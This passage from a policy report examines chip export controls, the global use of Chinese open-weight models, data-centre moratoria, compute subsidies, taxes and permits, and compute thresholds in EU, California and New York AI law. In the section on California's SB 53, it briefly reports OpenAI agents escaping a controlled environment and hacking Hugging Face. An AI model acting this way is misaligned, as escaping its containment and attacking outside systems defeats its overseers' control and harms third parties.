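Jin and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on how China's open AI work changed as the controls tightened. They combine Chinese policy documents, a list of open-model releases, GitHub activity, AI preprints with their authors' countries, data on the companies those authors work for, and the text of US patents.

Their main test counts forks on GitHub. A programmer who forks a project makes a personal copy of it that they can change. The researchers counted weekly forks in the five weeks on either side of four US measures:

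- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking
- the first rule on advanced AI chips, of 7 October 2022
- the expanded chip rule of 17 October 2023
- the rule changes of 2 December 2024.

They compared each week with the last week before the measure. They separated projects related to large language models (LLMs) from all others, and inferred where each fork came from by the time of day, counting forks made in any hour up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. The labels "China-associated" and "US-associated" therefore indicate only when someone copied a project, not who owns it.

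Across the four windows, China-associated forks of LLM projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, against 0.012 for US-associated forks. For a thousand projects, that is 143 extra forks a week against 12. The gap was widest around the rules that directly limited access to compute. The researchers also calculated a triple difference:

(China − US, LLM projects) − (China − US, other projects)

This removes anything that made Chinese programmers more active in general, as long as it affected both kinds of project equally.

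Chinese research on doing more with less compute also grew. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for topics such as compressing models, fine-tuning only a small part of a model, and running models on phones. After the 2022 controls, China's output on several of these topics rose relative to that of the United States. They describe this as a change in emphasis, but they compared numbers of contributions, not shares of each country's research. China's total AI output was also growing quickly, so part of the increase would have appeared even if Chinese researchers' priorities had stayed the same.

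US patents and applications, however, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although American researchers mention the Chinese models in preprints about as often as Chinese researchers do. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from naming Chinese models, and that patents therefore understate their use. Publication delay may also explain some of the gap, because the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. Many inventions from the period after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 therefore did not become public until the second half of 2026.

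### Why the forks do not settle the question

The time-of-day method is crude. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, and if the researchers did too, their China-associated hours run from 8 a.m. in Beijing to 2 a.m. the next day. Those 18 hours also cover the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York, while the US-associated series covers only the other six. Dividing each increase by its number of hours gives about 0.008 forks per hour of the day for the China-associated series and 0.002 for the US-associated one, so the China-associated response is four times as large rather than twelve. Some of the remaining difference may come from users in Europe and India.

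Holidays distort two of the windows. The week before the October 2022 rule fell almost entirely within China's National Day holiday, so forks were probably low and a return to normal would look like a reaction to the rule. The weeks after the December 2024 rule included Christmas, which would have reduced American activity. Comparing LLM projects with other projects should remove some of this effect but not all, because LLM projects may attract more forks to begin with and so lose more during a holiday.

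Model releases are another problem. DeepSeek published V3 in late December 2024, inside the last window. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), V3 put Chinese open models ahead of American ones that month in Arena, which ranks models by people's blind votes. DeepSeek can hardly have built V3 in response to a rule only a few weeks old, so programmers had an obvious reason to copy LLM projects in those weeks whatever the US government did. The first two windows also overlap by more than a week in September 2022, so the same forks count as activity after one measure and before the next.

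The Chinese government's support for open source predates all four measures. Jin and colleagues trace it to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, and the five-year plan adopted in 2021 made open source part of national digital policy. The controls may still have strengthened that support. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, calls it an open question whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity.

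Forks also do not measure developers' decisions to publish model weights. Someone can fork a project and never open it, or use a model heavily without forking anything. Many of the forked projects were American, so a rise in Chinese forks does not show that Chinese developers published more of their own models. Jin and colleagues write that US containment is "associated with" a more open Chinese ecosystem and that the pattern is consistent with a response to the controls, but they do not claim that the controls caused any company to publish its weights.

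Chan told Krywko that the restrictions make publishing model weights more attractive to Chinese developers but do not fully explain why they do it. The most defensible conclusion is close to this view, though nobody has measured how much the controls contributed.

### Foreign products built on Chinese models

Whatever the cause, developers around the world now use Chinese open-weight models heavily. Lambert and Brand counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that language models from China overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and the American ones had 723 million. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives, the versions other people adapt from a published model, in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026.

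Nearly all of those derivatives came from Alibaba's Qwen, which has models in many sizes, including very small ones. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the summer of 2026, with about 200 more appearing each day (Constellation Research, 2026). Alibaba's own figure at the time was over 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek and Kimi matter more among large models. By Lambert and Brand's count, DeepSeek handled 31% of the text that open models processed in January 2026 on OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose.

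These figures only roughly indicate use, because automated software tests download the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once counts once even if it serves millions of customers with it. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed about 60% of American companies' text in July 2026, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). That share excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run open models on their own machines. Closed providers, however, took 96% of spending on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, although that was before most of the Chinese growth.

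Evidence from individual companies is firmer. Two committees of the US House of Representatives questioned three American companies about their use of Chinese models and published a report in November 2026. Airbnb told them that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb has also said it mainly uses American models, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*.

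Other companies build their own models on Chinese ones. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX now owns, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The San Francisco legal AI company Harvey built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, Chen reports in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (2026) for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face report that 腾讯科技 summarises in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Singapore's national AI programme uses Qwen, and Huawei distributes DeepSeek's models in Africa, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

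Companies give cost and flexibility as their main reasons for choosing open-weight models. According to the House report discussed in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb said that closed models offered limited flexibility, whereas a company can retrain an open one on its own data.

Chip controls can affect American products in two opposite ways. If the controls make Chinese developers more willing to publish their models, American companies get cheap models and can run them on Nvidia chips that the Chinese developers are not allowed to buy. If the controls slow Chinese training, American companies wait longer for the next version. For example, if Kimi K4 is delayed, Harvey will have to wait or choose another base model. American developers may fill part of the gap. Nvidia and the start-up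 Reflection released open models for businesses in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

### What a chip rule cannot reach

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing one it has already trained. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot take them back, because other people have copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that users can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. The committee contrasts this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which the United States could find and remove, though at a cost of billions of dollars.

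How much hardware a user needs depends on the model. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, such a model needs less than 5 gigabytes of memory and fits on an ordinary laptop, which no AI chip rule covers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Mozilla lists a set-up of at least 64 AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware, so most people who download K3 cannot run it themselves.

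Large models therefore depend on companies with data centres, which governments can regulate. But chip rules don't restrict most of these companies. A company in Virginia or Frankfurt can run K3 for any customer the rules allow. Even a Chinese company that rents chips abroad to run K3 for its own staff could probably stay within the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP. Running one copy of K3 on 64 of Nvidia's B300 chips would use about 3.5 million TPP, so the limit would cover three copies.

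Governments that want to limit the use of published models have to restrict the users. A US order made public in October 2026 bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, and the House committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts, according to Mint. A wider ban would meet resistance. After the White House suggested in July that it might stop American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, which 235 companies had signed by that weekend, according to @IT. Political pressure can also influence companies without a ban. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

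Chinese developers may become less open. Moonshot attached stricter licence terms to K3 than to K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen3.8 model while publishing a smaller one under a permissive licence, according to @IT. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had asked leading AI companies whether foreigners should still be able to download their models freely. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from about late 2028, such as delaying the publication of weights until six months after a model's release. They think chip controls could bring these restrictions sooner by making training more expensive and driving out weaker developers, since Beijing can coordinate five companies far more easily than hundreds.

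## How limits on data-centre capacity affect the price and use of AI

An AI model needs chips and electricity for every answer, so a limit on data-centre capacity can affect users without changing any training run. No government has yet caused a large shortage this way. But in the spring of 2026, demand for AI agents grew faster than American companies could add chips, and their response suggests how a legal limit might affect users.

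Between October 2025 and late March 2026, use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface rose from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) a minute, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. The cloud company CoreWeave had already raised its prices by more than 20% and begun asking smaller customers to sign three-year contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.

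### How a shortage reaches users

Some of the extra cost reaches users as higher prices. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, sold its AI coding assistant Copilot to individuals for a flat monthly fee. In April 2026 GitHub said that a handful of requests now commonly cost it more than the fee. The Business Times' *The end of tokenmaxxing?* reports that GitHub has since begun charging by use. *Rising AI demand sees supplies dwindle and costs rise* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Anthropic also started charging some business customers for the computing power they use, on top of a fee per user, which could triple the bills of its heaviest users.

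Usage limits are the most direct evidence that capacity affects the use of AI. Anthropic had been tightening the limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, at peak hours. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its main paid plans and removed the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The new chips were due within a month, so the company could loosen the limits before they all arrived. GitHub had gone further in April, when it stopped accepting new individual subscribers.

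A company can also steer users to cheaper models. GitHub removed Anthropic's powerful Opus models from its cheaper Pro plan and advised subscribers to use, for simple tasks, models that count less towards their limits. Subscribers who reached the weekly limit could continue only if they let Copilot choose the model for them.

Providers can make reasoning models spend less time on each answer. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, and medium effort also made users' limits last longer. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave only slightly worse results. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change it.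 The company reversed the decision on 7 April.

Sources disagree about whether a chip shortage caused that change. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes it and two other faults as botched attempts to free computing capacity. Anthropic's Boris Cherny denied that the company had deliberately weakened the model, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but a default that makes usage limits last longer is useful only because usage is restricted.

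Agents use the most compute when many of them work at once. GitHub said it had introduced weekly limits to control the cost of long requests that run in parallel. It told subscribers near their limits to use the command that starts a group of agents sparingly.

Companies also drop whole products. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for coding and business tools. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects it was not pursuing for lack of compute. Other users faced outages. Anthropic's programming interface was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for about 23 hours. At the 99.99% availability that established cloud providers usually achieve, it would have been down for about 13 minutes.

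A shortage of data-centre capacity can happen without any regulation, because AI companies have to order capacity before they know how much customers will want. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said buying too much could bankrupt the company if demand falls short. A legal limit reduces capacity only where it is lower than what cautious companies would have built anyway.

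### What an agent can do with less compute

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much AI agents' results depend on compute by raising their token budget step by step and recording how their scores changed. Most tests give an agent a fixed number of tokens per task and report one score.

On tasks that test narrow hacking skills, success rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only by agents with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model finished a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

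AISI also estimated time horizons for the hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons on these tasks double every 4.7 months. A sevenfold difference is about 2.8 doublings, so the smaller budget lowers measured capability by the equivalent of about 13 months of progress.

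Limits on inference will probably matter more for future models. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older models do. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A fixed token budget therefore hides or prevents a growing share of what the newest models can do.

The effect of limiting compute depends on the task. Extra compute helps most when an agent can check its results, for instance by running the code it has written. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A programmer or a hacker would therefore lose much more from a tight token limit than someone asking a medical question.

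A shortage also doesn't set a limit on each task. A subscriber with a weekly allowance of 50 million tokens can use it all on one difficult problem. Higher prices don't limit individual tasks either. Google scheduled its prices for two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026, from $2 to $4 per million tokens read and from $10 to $20 per million tokens written, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026). The list gives no reason for the increase, which may not be due to a shortage. A 50-million-token task that cost between $100 and $500 at the old prices would cost between $200 and $1,000 at the new ones, depending on how much of the text the model writes. A bank or a criminal gang could easily pay that, but many students could not. Scarcity on this scale reduces how many people use a model's strongest abilities, and how often, more than it removes those abilities.

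Governments that want to know what a model can do therefore have to consider how much compute its users can afford. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) proposes that regulators monitor inference compute as well as the size of training runs.

### Moratoria and disclosure duties

The limits governments have placed on data centres so far are mostly about electricity, water and land. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reports that New York became the first US state to adopt a statewide pause on 14 July 2026. Executive Order 62 stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more until a state agency has studied the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Governor Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets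 no deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the pause does not apply to local permits, or to projects whose state applications were already complete. Existing data centres can keep running, so users would notice the effect only once the paused data centres would have opened. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* reports that in May 2026 companies planning data centres were asking to draw nearly 12 gigawatts from New York's grid. That is about six times the capacity OpenAI rented at the end of 2025, although some of those projects might never have gone ahead. By 2 December a stricter bill was on its way to the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t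 Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

New Mexico may also pause new large data-centre projects. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to do so on her first day in office, and legislators are drafting bills for the session that begins in January 2027, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). One proposal is a moratorium of about 18 months, and a handful of Democrats want a permanent ban. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026.

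St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year in August 2025, and several counties in Indiana and Georgia adopted their own pauses, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium after a state senator said the county had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action.

None of these measures sets terms for the AI that runs inside a data centre. New York comes closest, because it exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. A university can therefore build where a chatbot company can't, but the exemption doesn't depend on how either one's models behave. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviews 473 bills from state legislatures and Congress, of which 47 had become law or passed as resolutions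 by the end of July, all at state level. Sixteen imposed new rules on data centres, and nine cut existing incentives. Concern about AI products motivates some activists, but Bernard found it almost entirely absent from state bills.

The exception is a federal bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which Congress has not passed. It would impose a national moratorium until Congress adopts comprehensive AI safety laws and broad protections for workers, using the limit on capacity as leverage over the model and application layers.

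Malaysia, by contrast, wants data centres but also wants to know which chips are in them. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has said operators will have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. The requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The ministry has not yet issued an official notice, and the government expects to bring a wider data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

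*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the minister's stated aim is to stop companies from re-exporting restricted chips. Malaysia would learn little from the planned disclosures about how people use the chips. His ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Some operators may not have these details either, because they provide only the building and power while another company runs the computers.

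Limits on data centres in one place can shift construction elsewhere. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect American cloud companies that face restrictions at home to build more abroad, which could benefit Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. Malaysia has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of data-centre projects. A user in New York can get answers from a model running in Malaysia, so a state moratorium alone may barely affect prices. Many such limits at once, combined with slow grid connections, could have a larger effect. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that a delayed data centre would force Anthropic to limit usage, temporarily turn away new customers or buy scarcer, possibly more expensive compute elsewhere.

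### Subsidies for compute

Governments that worry about the cost of AI can also pay for some of the compute. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a four-step game to work out when this helps consumers. In the game, one provider owns a general model, and two competing firms adapt it into products such as legal assistants.

1. The provider sets a fine-tuning fee for each unit of training data and an inference fee for each query.
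2. Each firm decides how much data V to use for fine-tuning. Its product's quality is q = α + V, where α is the quality of the original model.
3. The firms see each other's quality and set their prices.
4. Consumers buy, and each purchase sends one query to the provider.

Demand for firm 1's product depends on its own price and quality and on how they compare with its rival's:

d<sub>1</sub> = 1 − p<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>p</sub>(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) + q<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>q</sub>(q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>)

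The two θ terms measure how readily consumers switch between firms in response to price and quality, respectively. Fine-tuning costs the provider c<sub>F</sub>V<sup>2</sup> in compute for each firm, and preparing the data costs the firm c<sub>V</sub>V<sup>2</sup>. Because V is squared, each extra unit of V costs more than the last.

A subsidy pays a share of the provider's compute costs. The provider then lowers its fine-tuning fee, the firms use more data, and their products improve. Consumers always gain, but the gain exceeds the subsidy's cost to the government only if c<sub>F</sub> + 2c<sub>V</sub> is below a certain level. The data cost c<sub>V</sub> counts twice because, to persuade a firm to use V units of data, the provider has to lower its per-unit fee by what the last unit costs the firm to prepare, 2c<sub>V</sub>V. The provider gives that discount on all V units.

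The table shows the difference in a numerical example where both θ terms equal 1, α equals 0, and a subsidy covers half of the compute cost.

| | Low costs | High costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost c<sub>F</sub> | 0.2 | 2 |
| Data cost c<sub>V</sub> | 0.6 | 2 |
| Data used by each firm, without and with the subsidy | 0.41 and 0.48 | 0.060 and 0.074 |
| Gain to consumers | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| Cost of the subsidy | 0.045 | 0.011 |

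When costs are high, firms do so little fine-tuning that a 23% increase adds hardly any quality. Preparing data remains expensive however much the government pays for compute, and the provider keeps its fee high because its share of the compute bill is still large. With these θ and α values, even a small subsidy pays for itself only if c<sub>F</sub> + 2c<sub>V</sub> is below about 1.9.

Above a certain subsidy rate, the firms fine-tune so much that the extra spending outweighs the improvement. Beijing's city government covers up to 30% of companies' computing expenses, and Shenzhen's covers up to 50%. Without estimates of the real costs, the model can't be used to judge whether those rates are too high.

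The model by Qian and colleagues suggests that subsidies are a poor remedy for a shortage of compute. A limit on capacity makes compute more expensive, which makes it more likely that subsidies will cost more than the benefits they bring. The model also assumes that the provider can buy as much compute as it wants at a rising cost. If a moratorium fixes the supply, subsidised firms may only bid up the price of the same chips. In the model, more competition on price helps consumers when costs are high, and more competition on quality always helps them. Rules that require clear prices or honest claims about quality might therefore work better than subsidies during a shortage.

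The largest omission is the cost of inference. The provider pays for fine-tuning but answers queries at no cost to itself, whereas in 2026 it was queries that strained GitHub's and Anthropic's capacity. Suppose, in an extended version of the model, that each query costs the provider a tenth of the price at which nobody would buy a product based on the original AI model. With the same θ and α values, the provider raises its inference fee by about half of that cost, and products become more expensive. The firms earn less from each sale and reduce their fine-tuning by 10%, which makes the products slightly worse. Use also falls by 10%, and consumers lose 19% of their surplus, the difference between what the products are worth to them and what they pay.

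### Taxes and tradable quotas

A government that wants to reduce the use of compute can tax it or issue a limited number of permits that companies can trade. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose permits to make AI companies more efficient, which would reduce emissions and help smaller firms. Their scheme would cover only inference because they fear that limiting all compute would harm research.

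In their model, a company uses x FLOP to answer its users' requests. More FLOP reduce the model's errors, which cost the company x<sup>−k</sup>, where k measures how quickly errors fall as compute rises. Each FLOP also costs a in electricity and equipment. The company does best with

x = (k / a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>

If the company also needs a permit for every FLOP, and permits sell for b each, then each FLOP costs a + b. Even a company with spare permits pays this price, because using a permit means giving up the money from selling it. The best amount falls to

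x = (k / (a + b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>

A tax of b on each FLOP gives the same formula. With k = 1, a permit or tax that doubles the cost of a FLOP makes the company use 29% less compute. But Bornstein and Bedi would give the permits away, so an efficient company could profit by selling some, whereas a tax takes money from every company.

A tax fixes the price of using compute, so use rises when demand grows. Under a strict cap the amount of compute is fixed, so the permit price rises instead, and it would have jumped in a spring like that of 2026. Bornstein and Bedi's proof does not capture this, because it assumes a fixed permit price at which a company can buy or sell as many permits as it likes. The proof shows that each company uses less compute than it would without permits, but not that all companies together stay within the cap.

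Bornstein and Bedi's method for handing out permits weakens the limit further. They would base each company's allowance on its own recent FLOP, multiplied by a benchmark for how much power a FLOP should need. A company that uses more compute one year would therefore get more permits later. If it is exactly as efficient as the benchmark, its future permits will roughly replace the ones it uses, so extra computation adds almost nothing to its permit costs. The scheme rewards companies for saving electricity but puts no firm ceiling on AI. Bornstein and Bedi accept free permits because they expect that companies required to buy permits would move abroad, a problem they call AI leakage.

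If permits were required only for inference, a company short of them could move chips from serving customers to research. It would then train its next model faster, while users would bear most of the burden of the limits.

Taxes avoid some of these problems but would have to be large. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to tax data centres $0.052 for each kilowatt-hour they use. Colossus 1 has about 1.4 kilowatts of power for each chip, so the tax would add roughly 7 cents to the cost of running a chip for an hour. That is less than 2% of the $4.08 hourly rent for a Blackwell chip in April 2026. The rent had risen by $1.33 in two months while demand kept growing.

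### When application companies would feel a shortage

In November 2026, Jia Zijian of Inspired AI told AFP that the chip controls had barely affected Chinese companies that build products on AI models, since few train their own. But the remote-access rule had taken effect only a week earlier, so these companies could still have been using rented chips that they or their suppliers will later lose.

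Price data from the same month support him. Paid use of large models rose 79% between October and November 2026, while the average price per token fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending rose only 8%. Chip rental prices rose over the same period, so higher chip costs do not always reach users straight away. EconoTimes attributes the fall in token prices to competition between model developers. But the average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no developer changes its prices. Some of the drop could therefore come from the kind of substitution that GitHub recommended to its subscribers.

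Jia's argument is about training, but application companies mostly buy inference. Whether they notice a shortage depends first on how many tokens their products use. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, and millions on an hour-long task. At the old Gemini 4 prices, a 1,000-token answer to a student costs at most one cent, and doubling the price adds at most another cent. For an agent that uses 5 million tokens on an hour's work, the same increase adds between $10 and $50. If Jia's company replaced its question-and-answer service with agents that tutored students for hours, it would become much more exposed to price increases.

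A company that relies on other developers' models can also be forced to limit their use. In April 2026, GitHub limited use of Copilot and turned away new subscribers because its customers had started giving long tasks to several agents at once. The models behind Copilot had not become worse, and no rule had cut GitHub's supply of chips.

The second condition is where the suppliers get their chips. If a supplier runs short of chips, as Moonshot did in July 2026, a company that uses an open-weight model can switch to another host that has spare ones. Chinese application companies will find it harder to switch if the remote-access rule closes off overseas data centres while their users are demanding more agents.

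Companies that adapt models are in between. They may not need the most advanced chips, but in Qian and colleagues' economic model, competing firms improve their products by fine-tuning, so more expensive compute lowers quality even if no firm trains a model from scratch.

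## Training-compute thresholds as triggers for duties on models

Training-compute thresholds determine which developers have extra legal duties, without taking chips away from anyone. A developer that trains a model above the threshold may have to test it for dangerous abilities, report accidents and protect the model's parameters from theft. Most of these duties don't apply to models below the threshold, and developers may train as many of those as they like.

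A developer training a model on 20,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold for special duties under European law, after about two weeks. Passing 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold under Californian law, would take nearly five months.

### The rules in Europe, California and New York

Under Articles 51 to 55 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. Developers of designated models and those above the threshold must evaluate them, including by trying to make them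 misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware they run on. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to fine companies from August 2026.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing commits a company to certain procedures, but outsiders cannot tell how well it follows them.

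California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment points out that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so its duties can begin before a training run ends. Companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have extra duties. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed the threshold.

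Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their own models internally, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

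According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but sets no particular standard for doing so. Unlike the European law, it doesn't tell developers which tests to run.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's compute and revenue tests but allows only 72 hours to report most incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The largest developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, must register with the state by the day the law takes effect, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and adds independent audits.

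| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which duties apply | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Revenue above which extra duties apply | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Testing | Compulsory | Developers disclose what they do | Developers disclose what they do |
| Time to report an incident | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
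| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Little is known about compliance so far. New York's duties have not begun, although its attorney general announced a unit to enforce them in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that California is still working out questions such as how detailed companies' plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while giving officials the means to check what they say.

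The clearest test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blames the reliance on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. But the definition of an incident may matter as much. According to the National Law Review's summary, incidents include a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. A hack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage might meet none of these tests, in which case lowering the compute threshold would not have made it reportable.

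### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* treats a compute threshold as a first filter. A developer has to reserve chips before a training run starts, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take before anyone can test the model's abilities. A regulator can later check the figure from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without running the model.

Compute thresholds exempt most companies. Training with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million, and with 10<sup>25</sup> about $14 million, at the $2 per chip-hour rental price that DeepSeek assumed and 40% of an H100's peak speed. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model seldom spends that much on training. New York also exempts some academic research.

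A fixed compute threshold will cover more models as developers buy more chips. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10<sup>26</sup> (90% intervals). They expect the number of models added above each threshold to rise every year. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

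Such a moving threshold would be awkward to put into law, because a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest training runs, which AI companies usually keep secret. The forecast extrapolates from the growth of training runs, so developers that improve their models mainly through better algorithms may cross the threshold less often than the forecast implies.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

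Because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability takes, a fixed threshold misses more capable models each year. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, then after t years a model that once needed C FLOP needs

C / 6<sup>t</sup>

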